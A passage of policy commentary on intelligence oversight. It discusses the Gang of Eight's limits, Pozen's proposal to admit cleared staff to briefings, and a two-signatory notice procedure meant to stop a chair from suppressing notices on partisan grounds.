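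Overseers may learn everything and still be unable to act. The Gang of Eight had this problem with the surveillance programme, and Pozen thinks the simplest and most important remedy is to let cleared staff attend the briefings. He would also allow repeat meetings and rotate the membership. Sagar's worry about party loyalty needs a different remedy. Either the chair or the ranking member should be able to demand an interview with the second signatory and, once the expiry date has passed, take the matter to the full committee. A chair from the President's party could not then suppress a notice alone. The ranking member could misuse this power for partisan ends, but only in front of colleagues in a closed room, which limits the damage. Overseers would still need votes, money or a subpoena to stop a programme, but they would have a dated record with two names on it and would know whom to question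 first.
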